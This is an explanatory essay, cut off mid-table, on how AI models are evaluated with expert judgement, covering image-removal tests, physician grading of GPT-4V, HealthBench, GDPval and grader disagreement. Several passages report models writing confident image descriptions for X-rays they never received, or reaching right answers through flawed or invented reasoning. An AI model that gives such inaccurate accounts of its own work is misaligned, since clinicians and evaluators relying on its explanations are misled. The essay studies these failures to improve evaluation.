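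Models differ greatly in how much they depend on the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) replaced every X-ray with the same photograph of a cat. One group of models then said "no" whenever they answered a question about whether a finding was present, so they kept only 25 to 41 per cent of their correct answers. Mistral-Small-4-119B kept 87 per cent, and LLaVA-Med-7B kept all of them. Gemma-4-26B often declined to answer on the grounds that the picture did not show a chest, which is surely the best response. Swapping or removing the image takes little effort, and it would be sensible to do so before concluding that any model reads images.

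### Physicians grade the reasons

Experts can also grade a model's reasons separately from its answer. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, did this for GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepted images. They gave the model 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and told it to write its response in three parts: a description of the image, the relevant medical knowledge, and step-by-step reasoning. Nine physicians answered the questions in their own specialties, then graded each part of GPT-4V's response as correct, partially correct or incorrect, with the journal's official explanation for reference.

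GPT-4V chose the right option 81.6 per cent of the time, compared with 77.8 per cent for the physicians working without reference materials. But 35.5 per cent of its 169 correct answers had a flaw in at least one part of the explanation. The image description was flawed in 27.2 per cent of these answers, the reasoning in 12.4 per cent and the medical knowledge in 8.9 per cent. In one case GPT-4V correctly identified malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions, photographed from different angles, had the same cause.

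These figures are less exact than they look. Only one physician graded each response in the main analysis. When Jin and colleagues had a second physician grade 34 of the cases, agreement between graders (Cohen's kappa) was 0.70 for the reasoning but only 0.47 for the image descriptions, where most of the flaws were. Physicians who answered more questions correctly themselves tended to find more flaws, so weaker graders may have missed some. Nobody graded the physicians' own reasoning, which might also have contained mistakes even when their answers were correct.

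Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions*, showed health care professionals explanations by GPT-4V and by experts without revealing which was which. For the 95 questions that GPT-4V answered correctly, the professionals had no preference in 61 cases, preferred the expert's explanation in 19 and preferred GPT-4V's in 15. These results don't contradict the earlier study, because an explanation can be as appealing as an expert's and still misdescribe the image, and explanations were checked for specific errors only when the answer was wrong.

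Newer models still have this problem. In *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026) tested models released in November 2025 on 94 questions. Two radiologists rated how well each response described the image findings, on a scale from 1 to 5, and separately rated the response as a whole. The researchers also asked the questions without the images, and with images from other questions.

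| | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with the right images | 83 | 75 | 75 |
| Correct without images | 72 | 73 | 76 |
| Correct with images from other questions | 65 | 69 | 71 |
| Responses with poorly rated findings (2.5 or below) | 13 | 34 | 27 |
| Correct answers that must have had poorly rated findings | at least 2 | at least 15 | at least 8 |

The last row is calculated from the others. GPT-5.1 gave 19 wrong answers but received poor ratings for 34 responses, so at least 15 of its 75 correct answers came with a poor description of the images. In one question about a pregnant woman with an ovarian cyst, every model chose the right diagnosis, while two of five newly qualified radiologists did not. But GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 did not mention a nodule in the cyst wall that could have been a sign of cancer, and GPT-5.1 also put the cyst on the wrong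 side of the body.

A right answer without the image can be more than luck, because a patient's history can point to the diagnosis and doctors use it too. But the score then measures something other than image reading. Yao and colleagues removed questions that several text-only models could answer. On the remaining questions, the best models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, scored only 55 to 57 per cent. Their check of individual steps again found that most errors involved misread images rather than faulty inference.

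### Checking every step

Engineering problems allow a more exact check, because a program can calculate in advance the intermediate quantities in a standard solution. Gull, Safder and colleagues (2026) call these quantities milestones in *ENGTRACE*. Fifteen experts, three from each of five branches of engineering, labelled every step, every milestone and the final answer in 300 responses from five language models. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.966 on final answers, 0.880 on milestones and 0.781 on steps. The experts evidently found it harder to agree on where a solution had gone wrong than on whether its final answer was right.

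The experts found 178 wrong steps in responses whose final answer was correct, and 175 of them were calculation slips. For example, a model might write 0.95300 instead of 0.95263, which may not change a rounded answer. Correct answers based on wrong principles were very rare. The correctness of the final answer almost perfectly predicted whether the experts judged the reasoning sound, with an AUC of 0.974.

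This result is much more reassuring than the one for GPT-4V, probably because most of these answers are numbers or formulas, which a wrong method seldom produces by accident. On a quiz with five options, a model that misreads the image will still choose the right answer fairly often.

Grading the steps can still separate models that score about the same on final answers. Gull and colleagues later tested eleven newer models, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored about 99 per cent. An automatic check found a calculation that did not follow from its own numbers in 0.6 per cent of DeepSeek's correct answers and 14.3 per cent of Claude's. Claude wrote out more of its arithmetic, which gave it more chances to make a mistake, so the gap does not show that it reasons worse.

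The numerical checks can miss errors in a solution's explanation when the calculation is correct. The researchers planted 60 misstated rules in sound solutions. One, for example, defined the hydraulic radius of a channel as perimeter divided by area (it is the reverse), but the correct calculation was left in place. The numerical checks caught none of the 60, and language models acting as judges caught at most about a third.

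Advani reports far more flawed reasoning in a study of 10,734 written solutions by three small models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B). The models answered school mathematics problems, science questions and questions that require combining several facts. Depending on the model, between 50 and 69 per cent of the correct answers had reasoning that Advani calls fundamentally flawed.

That description is too strong, given how the study measured flaws. Three language models scored each step 1 for correct, 0.5 for partly flawed and 0 for wrong, and a solution counted as flawed if its average was below 0.8. This cutoff counts a two-step solution with one partly flawed step as flawed, because it averages 0.75, but not a five-step solution with one completely wrong step, which averages 0.8. Automated scoring can also raise false alarms. Gull and colleagues checked one language model's flags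 on steps behind correct answers against the experts' labels and found that only 7 of 15 were real errors. Advani's study is good evidence that small models often make mistakes on the way to a right answer, but the exact share is doubtful, and the study provides little evidence about today's leading models.

The evidence on stronger models is mixed. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) compares GPT-5.2 with its reasoning mode on and off. The model detected about 96 per cent of falsified definitions in both settings. Its reasons were almost always correct with the mode on, but some were wrong with it off. Detection rates alone would not have shown this benefit of the reasoning mode.

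In medicine, *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.56 between the quality of 17 models' reasoning and their accuracy. One model, GPT-OSS 120B, scored 8.9 out of 10 for reasoning but had below-median accuracy. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher correlation, 0.85, for ten models tested on real hospital cases. But the same panel of three language models scored both the diagnosis and the reasoning, so a correct diagnosis may have made the reasoning look better.

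A model can also reach the right diagnosis without collecting the evidence for it. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has models question a simulated patient and order tests in 333 cases written by clinicians. Claude Opus 5 named the right diagnosis in 90.7 per cent of cases, but it also asked about everything the clinicians considered essential and carried out all the required actions in only 29.4 per cent. GPT-6 Astra's figures were 87.4 and 24.3 per cent. Missed actions, such as tests and referrals, accounted for most of the gap. Claude Opus 5 covered 90 per cent of the required topics on average, but completed all the required actions in only 44 per cent of cases.

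This comes closer to scoring know-how than an ordinary answer key does. But the standard is strict. A typical case requires four topics and five actions, and missing any one of them means failure, even if another competent doctor would have skipped the same test.

### Answers and proofs in mathematics

Mathematics contests often ask for a single number, and a model may find it by spotting a pattern in small cases without proving that the pattern continues. Gull and colleagues cite research in which as many as half of language models' correct answers to competition problems rested on erroneous steps. Evaluators can instead ask for a full proof and have mathematicians grade it, or ask for a proof in a formal language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. With a formal proof, people still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the problem they meant.

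Even a flawless proof may not give experts the explanation they want, because a computer can confirm every step of a long argument without anyone understanding why the result is true.

### Is tested reliability enough?

A doctor may reply that patients need correct diagnoses more than understanding. The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for this view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand lithium. Convincing theories have also led them to use treatments that trials later showed to be useless or harmful. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful testing of a system's accuracy can matter more than an explanation of how it works. He would limit each system to the tasks on which it has passed such tests.

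The argument fits well with reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended a version of reliabilism for medical AI in 2021. They judge a system by its robustness, its record in earlier use and what experts know about the field, as well as by its test score.

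Some of the evidence above supports London. The text-only model in *Mirage* wrote persuasive explanations of X-rays it had never received, and a simple measurement of accuracy with the images removed exposed it. Written reasons, even sound ones, may also differ from whatever produced the answer. But London's argument depends on being able to test reliability properly, and three kinds of case make that difficult.

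A model that reaches right answers for wrong reasons may fail when conditions change. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the correct option in medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". The accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell from 85 to 49 per cent. The new version is harder, because the model has to rule out every diagnosis on the list, but such a large fall suggests that much of the original score depended on recognising a familiar answer.

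London could reasonably say that developers should retest a system whenever conditions change, but using the pneumonia model would itself have changed the conditions. No amount of testing on past records from those hospitals would have revealed the danger. A clinical trial might have, but only by sending patients with asthma home. Researchers found the danger by reading the rule, without putting anyone at risk.

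An average can hide a model's failures on rare conditions. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked five openly available models 6,048 questions about chest X-rays. In 432 of these the model had to recognise a collapsed lung, and two of the models missed every one. Missing all 432 lowers overall accuracy by only 7 percentage points. The models' explanations did not help, since they named the signs of a collapsed lung and then stated that the signs were absent. Counting errors separately for each diagnosis exposed the failure, which supports London's position.

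But separate counts require enough cases. To be 95 per cent confident that a system misses fewer than one case in twenty, an evaluator needs about 60 confirmed cases with no misses. If the condition appears in one scan in 10,000, that means collecting some 600,000 scans, or gathering cases from many hospitals and accepting that their equipment and patients differ. *HalluCXR* (2026) suggests that rare findings need this attention most, because the six models it covers tended to miss them and to report common findings that were absent. For very rare conditions, an expert who checks whether the system looks for the right signs may provide useful evidence long before the error rate is known.

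London's argument is weakest where experts dispute the outcome itself, as with bone age or borderline plasma cells. Bassett and colleagues had panels of two specialists diagnose 300 patients from a South African hospital and used their conclusions as ground truth. They then asked the most senior specialists to decide 20 cases in which the panels and the AI models disagreed most, and the verdicts favoured the models over the original panels. Because these cases were chosen for extreme disagreement, they cannot show how often the panels were wrong overall, but an ordinary accuracy score would have counted the models' better diagnoses as errors. In such cases the measured reliability is only agreement with a particular group of experts, and someone still has to examine the evidence and reasons on each side to decide who is right.

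## How expert judgement is collected and turned into a score

To turn expert judgement into a score, an evaluator has to choose the experts and the cases, find out what the experts look for, hide whose work they are grading, and combine their grades. For HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, physicians wrote down in advance what a good answer should contain. For GDPval, another OpenAI test, professionals instead compared finished pieces of work and said which was better.

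### Choosing the experts and the cases

The GDPval benchmark consists of tasks from 44 occupations. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI recruited professionals for it. Applicants needed at least four years' experience and a record of recognition or promotion, and they had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. The average recruit had 14 years' experience. People who are good at a job may still be poor at grading it, so it would make sense to test graders first on a few outputs with known errors.

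The number of graders matters too. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) pools seven medical studies in which just 11 physicians gave all 9,217 scores. Each physician gave more than 800 scores on average, so one unusually strict grader could noticeably lower a system's result.

An evaluator can choose cases to represent ordinary work or to expose weaknesses. OpenAI designed GDPval to represent ordinary work. It took the nine sectors that each contribute over 5 per cent of US gross domestic product, picked the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each, and asked professionals for tasks based on their own jobs. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the professional's own finished work. Other experts checked that the tasks were realistic, and each task went through five human reviews on average. A typical task takes a professional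 about seven hours.

OpenAI looked for weaknesses in models when it built HealthBench Professional, a harder medical test released in April 2026. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review for clinicians, OpenAI chose the final 525 tasks from 15,079 candidates and made difficult cases about 3.5 times as common as they would otherwise have been. About a third of the tasks came from physicians trying to make a model fail.

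Testing a model on a larger share of difficult cases than it would meet in everyday use changes what its average score means. Suppose a model scores 70 on ordinary cases and 40 on difficult ones. Its average is 67 if 10% of the cases are difficult and 59.5 if 35% are, although the model is the same. Difficult cases are useful for comparing strong models, but the resulting score doesn't estimate how well a model does in everyday use.

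### Drawing out the experts' criteria

When asked to list their criteria, experts tend to give the textbook version of the job. They leave out much of their know-how because they no longer notice themselves using it. Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for recovering that know-how, often through interviews about concrete cases.

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed one of these methods, the critical decision method, while studying fire commanders. The expert first recounts a difficult case from experience. The interviewer then goes back over it, builds a timeline and marks each point where the expert made a judgement. For each point, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, what they expected to happen and what else they considered doing. The interviewer ends with hypothetical questions, such as what a beginner would have missed.

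A radiologist might say, for example, that a faint shadow was worrying only because it wasn't on the mammogram from two years earlier. The evaluator can turn that remark into a criterion for whether the system uses earlier images, or asks for them if it has none.

Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used the method in the early 1990s with nurses who looked after premature babies. The nurses could often tell that a baby was developing an infection but found it hard to say how. By asking about particular babies, the researchers compiled a list of signs, some of which were missing from the medical literature of the time. One weakness of the method is that people reconstruct their memories and may give reasons they only thought of afterwards. It also takes a lot of skilled interviewing, which is hard to provide for thousands of cases.

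Once several experts have suggested criteria, somebody has to decide which to keep. In an open meeting, a senior or confident person can sway the rest. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, avoids this by collecting opinions anonymously over several rounds. For example, each expert might rate the importance of 30 proposed criteria from 1 to 9 and give reasons. An organiser then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the ratings and reasons, and the experts rate the criteria again. The rounds continue until the ratings settle or enough experts agree.

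In an early RAND experiment with the Delphi method, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and after five rounds the estimates were much closer together. But such agreement may come from people moving towards the middle rather than learning the right answer. A Delphi panel can also vote out a criterion that only one specialist understands, so it helps to record what the panel rejected and why.

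The criteria also have to be specific enough to check. "Tells the patient to call an ambulance" leaves much less to the grader's judgement than "gives good safety advice". *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) starts from a clinician's model answer to each of five difficult scenarios and divides the answers into 184 weighted criteria. Each criterion checks one thing and doesn't overlap with the others, so that the same point isn't rewarded or punished twice.

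On this test, three leading models from early 2026 all failed to meet the same 55 of the 108 most important criteria. The models may have missed a great deal that matters, or the criteria may partly reflect how one clinician happened to answer. Giving the same scenarios to other clinicians would help show which.

### Grading blind and combining the grades

Graders may be harsher or more lenient if they know that a machine wrote an answer. Evaluators therefore remove names, shuffle the order of the answers and keep graders from seeing each other's verdicts. But complete blinding is difficult. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the style and content alone, and they acknowledge that experts may have recognised some models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Rewriting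 every output in one neutral style would hide these signs, but it would also change the work being evaluated.

Evaluators can combine grades by taking the average or median, or by having an adjudicator decide. If three physicians grade an answer 4, 4 and 1 out of 5, the average is 3 and the median is 4. Both scores are too high if the third physician spotted a dangerous drug interaction that the others missed. An adjudicator who reads all three explanations can discover this, but adjudication takes more expert time and leaves the final grade to one person.

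### HealthBench: judgement written down in advance

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 and built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. It contains 5,000 conversations, in 49 languages, between an AI model and a patient or clinician. Some are synthetic, and others come from people looking for a model's weak points. The model under test writes the next reply, and a language model checks it against a rubric, a list of criteria with points that physicians wrote for that conversation. The rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria in all. The physicians' judgement enters the score through the criteria and their points, so no physician has to read the new reply.

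Each criterion carries positive points for something a reply should do or negative points for something it should not. The score for a reply is

score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

Suppose someone describes chest pain. The rubric gives 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance and 5 for explaining what to do while they wait, and it takes away 8 for recommending an unsafe medicine. A reply that mentions the ambulance and recommends the medicine, but does not say what to do while waiting, meets the first and third criteria:

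(10 − 8) / (10 + 5) = 2/15 = 0.13

A reply that only recommends the unsafe medicine would score −8/15, or about −0.53. A single reply can have a negative score, but the average over all conversations is clipped to the range 0 to 1.

Because the score is a sum of points, good content can offset dangerous content. A reply that does all three things scores 7/15, or 0.47, while a harmless reply that only explains what to do while waiting scores 0.33, so the reply with the unsafe medicine scores higher. An evaluator who considers certain errors unacceptable should count them separately as well as in the total.

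Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the test in a collection linked to the UK government, illustrates the scoring with the example of a woman who needs insulin but is afraid of needles. The rubric offers 5 points for explaining why she needs insulin, 7 for instructions on safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear and 4 for telling her to consult a doctor about the dose. It deducts 8 for invented clinical information and 2 for an overly technical explanation. The sample reply gets all 22 positive points and no deductions, so it scores 1.

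An ordinary answer key would not account for someone's fear of needles. About 16 per cent of HealthBench's criteria concern awareness of context, which includes asking for missing information before giving advice. These criteria come closest to testing know-how. Another 39 per cent concern completeness, 33 per cent concern accuracy, and the rest cover communication and following instructions.

The weight on completeness may help explain why physicians who wrote replies without AI scored only 0.13, compared with 0.49 for OpenAI's models from April 2025. A doctor who sends a short, correct answer can miss most of the available points, so the low score doesn't show that the physicians' advice was bad. Physicians who could see those models' replies while writing their own scored 0.48, which was no improvement on the models' score. Physicians sometimes disagreed about whether a reply met a criterion,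 which limits how precise any of these scores can be.

### HealthBench Professional

For the professional version, physicians used ChatGPT for clinical work, documentation and research. Each conversation then went through three phases. First, the physician who created the conversation wrote its rubric, in which each criterion could be worth from −10 to +10 points, and rated the model's response from 1 to 7. Another physician then reviewed the conversation for realism and difficulty and checked the rubric. A final adjudication settled ambiguities and confirmed that the content was clinically accurate. At least three physicians worked on every task.

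OpenAI also added a penalty for length. On a scale where full marks are 100, a reply loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, so a reply of 4,000 characters loses about 5.9. OpenMFM reports that a more verbose setting made replies about 1,300 characters longer and raised the score by 3.9 points before the penalty. For a reply already over the limit, the penalty for 1,300 extra characters is 3.8 points, which cancels almost all of the gain.

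The baseline came from physicians in the relevant specialty, who completed the same tasks with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the overall scores from April 2026, and OpenMFM gives the breakdown.

| | ChatGPT for Clinicians (with GPT-5.4) | GPT-5.4 alone | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
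| Consultations | 51.0 | about 51 | 42.7 |
| Writing and documentation | 64.1 | 34.6 | 32.1 |
| Medical research | 67.0 | 58.1 | 56.3 |
| Overall | 59.0 | 48.1 | 43.7 |

OpenAI's clinical product had no advantage over the plain model in consultations. Its biggest lead was in writing and documentation, where the plain model did only slightly better than physicians. On typical cases from ordinary use, the product scored 69.0 and physicians scored 55.7, but their scores did not differ statistically significantly on difficult ones.

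Newer models score higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives length-adjusted scores of 63.4 for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9 for Claude Fable 5, 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Later that month, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench values in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) because it had set up the evaluations wrongly, so the 63.4 may be out of date.

OpenAI built the test, ran it on its own models and on Claude, and published the comparison, which is a reason for caution. However, the choice of cases may put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. Physicians rated difficulty by how those models performed, so the test probably includes more of those models' weak points than of their competitors'.

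### GDPval: comparing finished work

In GDPval, professionals rank pieces of work without a list of criteria. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public, a professional from the relevant occupation sees the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human expert, then ranks the work and explains the ranking in writing. Each comparison takes over an hour on average.

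Each ranking shows whether a model beat, tied with or lost to the human. If a grader puts model A first, the human second and model B third, A has a win and B has a loss. Patwardhan and colleagues had each model do every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, so each model had nine comparisons per task. A model with three wins, two ties and four losses on a task wins or ties 5/9 of its comparisons, or 56 per cent. If a tie counts as half a win, its score is 4/9, or 44 per cent.

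OpenAI's headline figure counts ties as wins for the model, so a model as good as the human would score above 50 per cent if there were any ties. If a fifth of comparisons were ties, for example, it would win 40 per cent and its headline figure would be 60 per cent. The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 per cent of comparisons, so graders preferred the human's work in just over half. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2.

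Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a stronger model could replace the human as the opponent once models win nearly every time. Win rates against different opponents aren't directly comparable, but evaluators can link them with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a contestant of strength a beats one of strength b with probability a / (a + b). Suppose model A beats the human 67 per cent of the time and model B beats A 75 per cent of the time. Strengths of 1 for the human, 2 for A and 6 for B fit these results, so B should beat the human in 6/7 of comparisons, or 86 per cent, even if nobody has compared them. This assumes that quality lies on a single scale. GDPval's results cast some doubt on that, because Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy.

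### What the two designs reveal

HealthBench takes up most of its experts' time at the start, when physicians write the rubrics. A language model can then apply them to any number of new systems. GDPval needs experts again for every new model. Nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks is 1,980 comparisons. At an hour each, they would take one person about a year of full-time work, although ranking several outputs together may save some time. OpenAI offers an automated grader but does not consider it a full substitute for the experts.

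A rubric shows which criteria a reply failed, and evaluators can add up the failures by type. A win rate doesn't show why a model lost, so Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the graders' written explanations. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they had not fully followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. Graders can describe problems that nobody thought to put in a rubric, but some of their explanations were too unclear to classify.

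Style affects scores in both designs. GDPval's graders could consider appearance, which is reasonable when the task is to make a slide presentation. GPT-5 had been leaving black squares in over half of its PDFs. When the researchers told it to check its work and inspect the layout, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The model could already produce better work, so its original win rate partly measured how OpenAI had prompted it. On HealthBench, longer replies have more chances to meet positive criteria, so the professional version penalizes length. That penalty could lower the score of a long reply whose details the patient needs.

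Neither design covers the whole of an expert's job. HealthBench scores a single reply to a conversation that is already written. GDPval's tasks come with all the necessary context, whereas experts at work often have to figure out what the task is. GDPval also leaves out tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge, communication between people or a company's own software. A high win rate on GDPval is therefore good evidence that a model can do well-specified computer work, but much weaker evidence that it could replace the person who does that work.

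### Can fixed criteria anticipate every answer?

Critics of rubrics argue that nobody can list every possible mistake in advance. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this using medical answers written by o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. Another model inserted one error into each copy of an answer, such as a wrong dose, a missed warning or an invented study. Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, examined 117 pairs of answers. In 80 per cent of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

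The researchers then scored the original and altered answers with the same rubric. The most common result was a tie. They also calculated how often the original scored higher, counting a tie as half, so chance would give 0.5. HealthBench reached only 0.599. A test would get 0.60 if, for example, the original won 30 per cent of the pairs, lost 10 per cent and tied the rest. HealthBench Professional did little better than chance, probably in part because its rubrics averaged 2.16 criteria per task, compared with 11.45 for HealthBench.

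Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, although clinicians strongly agreed that these errors mattered. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high barely changed the score. A reply can meet a criterion for recommending a medicine even when the dose is dangerous. Poor automated grading doesn't fully explain the results, because ties were still the most common outcome when Farrow and colleagues tried two other grading models on part of the HealthBench data.

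Fixed criteria can also penalise good answers. If a rubric follows one clinician's preferred treatment, a reply that recommends an equally sound alternative may lose points. Farrow and colleagues did not test this, but as with a single expert's label, the score would depend on one person's judgement, here spread over more items.

Better criteria can improve a rubric. Farrow and colleagues found that criteria written for a particular question detected errors better than general ones (0.61 against 0.54). In a separate test with especially subtle errors, removing the criteria that checked specific facts increased ties from 3.6 to 39 per cent. When the researchers added a criterion for each type of planted error, the rubric detected 91 per cent of the invented evidence and 62 per cent of the treatment errors. But the researchers knew which errors to look for, and the new criteria also flagged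 real studies as invented, especially recent ones that the grading model had no information about.

Another option is to check each factual claim in an answer against outside sources. Farrow and colleagues did this for 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties, and the check flagged the planted error in about 78 per cent of them. It also flagged claims in 55 per cent of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may have been correct, but a clinician would still have to sort through many flags.

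An expert who reads a whole answer, as GDPval's graders can, may notice a mistake that no list mentions. The same planted errors could be used to test whether they would notice a wrong dose. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) suggest a more open-ended method in which experts question an AI system directly. They argue that a few hours of this can reveal more than benchmark scores. They say the expert should know that the system is a computer program and how it is built, and for specialist tasks they suggest a panel with both an AI expert and a specialist in the field. Such a session is hard to repeat and gives no score that others can compare. It would work well before the rubric is written, because the experts can turn each failure they find into a criterion.

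## When expert graders disagree

In HealthBench, physicians who checked the same reply against the same criterion disagreed in more than a fifth of cases. Three psychiatrists who graded chatbot responses about mental health also had low agreement, and they often disagreed about what makes a response good.

### When expertise is reliable

Gary Klein, who developed the interviews with fire commanders, spent much of his career studying what experts get right, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his on their mistakes. They had expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough that some cues reliably go with what happens next, and the expert needs long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn those cues. A nurse who looks after premature babies meets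 both conditions, because a baby with an infection soon shows obvious symptoms. Someone who forecasts political events decades ahead meets neither. Experts' confidence is a poor guide to their skill, since people can feel equally sure with or without it.

The same person can be skilled at one task and not at another. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, which found that livestock judges and test pilots performed well, psychiatrists and court judges performed poorly, and physicians belonged in both groups.

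Physicians get much worse feedback from grading AI systems than from treating patients. A physician who treats many people with chest pain sees what happens to them, but one who grades a chatbot's reply about chest pain doesn't find out what the reader did next. Clinical experience probably helps physicians spot a wrong dose, but it is less clear that it helps them predict whether a frightened person will follow the advice.

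Simple formulas have also long matched or beaten expert predictions. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, and the formulas did at least as well in almost all of them. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) extended the comparison to 136 studies. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the clinicians were clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. The clinicians often had more information. In one study, counsellors predicted students' college grades from test scores, school records, questionnaires and an interview. A formula that used only an aptitude test and school grades did about as well for women and better for men.

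Expert graders disagree partly because their own judgements are inconsistent. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment from 1970 in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher, Lewis Goldberg, built a formula to imitate each clinician. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they weighted the same answers the same way every time.

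These studies had outcomes to check the predictions against, which graders of AI systems usually lack. They still suggest that evaluators should ask experts for separate observations and combine them with a formula. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy, a formula using ratings based partly on clinical impressions correctly predicted 90 per cent of the remissions, while the psychiatrists predicted 52 per cent. HealthBench's rubrics also combine separate judgements by formula, but physicians chose the point values themselves instead of fitting them to patients' outcomes.

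### Where HealthBench's physicians disagree

OpenAI published physicians' grades along with HealthBench. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these grades, given by 186 physicians. For each grade, a physician read a conversation and a model's reply and decided whether the reply met one criterion. The grades cover 29,511 pairs of a reply and a criterion, nearly all graded by two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of the pairs. Because they said "met" 77 per cent of the time, they would often have agreed by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.37.

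To find out where the variation comes from, Borgohain and Mariathas counted each "met" as 1 and each "not met" as 0, then divided the variance of these labels into three parts.

| Source | Share of variance | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians say "met" more often than others |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Replies meet some criteria more often than others |
| Remainder, assigned to the case | 81.8% | Everything else, including differences between replies and physicians' reactions to a particular case |

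The physician's share corresponds to a typical difference of about 7 percentage points in how often physicians say "met". Two physicians can still disagree often, because they can accept the same number of replies but different ones. Replacing unusually strict or lenient graders would therefore do little to reduce disagreement. When the researchers removed the votes of seven outliers, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

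The 81.8 per cent includes real differences in quality between replies as well as disagreement, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no separate term for the case. They attribute the figure to physicians' reactions to particular cases and to chance. With yes-or-no labels, the variance within cases is half the share of pairs that disagree, or about 0.11 here, and the total variance is 0.18. Disagreement over the same case therefore accounts for roughly 60 per cent of the variance, and differences between cases account for the rest.

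Very little predicted which cases would divide the physicians. The criterion explained only 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in disagreement, and a statistical model that used features such as the length of the reply did only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.58). Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians had separately classified some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Graders disagreed on 28.0 per cent of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4 per cent where the only uncertainty was in the medical knowledge itself and 13.2 per cent where there was no uncertainty.

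One likely reason expert graders disagree is that they fill in missing details differently. Suppose someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe with their other tablets but does not name them. One physician may imagine a healthy 30-year-old and another an elderly patient on a blood thinner, so they judge the same reassuring reply differently. If the question is instead about a treatment for which the evidence is inconclusive, both physicians may know this and agree that a good reply should say so.

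Borgohain and Mariathas did not test this explanation, and the conversations may have differed in other ways, such as how hard their criteria were to apply. The type of uncertainty explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement. A better test would be to add the missing details to a random half of the conversations and see whether physicians then agreed more.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

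In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to grade 360 responses to invented messages about mental health. The responses came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, and the psychiatrists did not know which model had written each one. After spending 90 minutes discussing the rubric and practising on examples, they gave each response eight grades from 1 to 5, with 5 the best.

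The table gives each psychiatrist's average grade and the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single grader. Researchers commonly regard an ICC below 0.40 as poor.

| Quality graded | A | B | C | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
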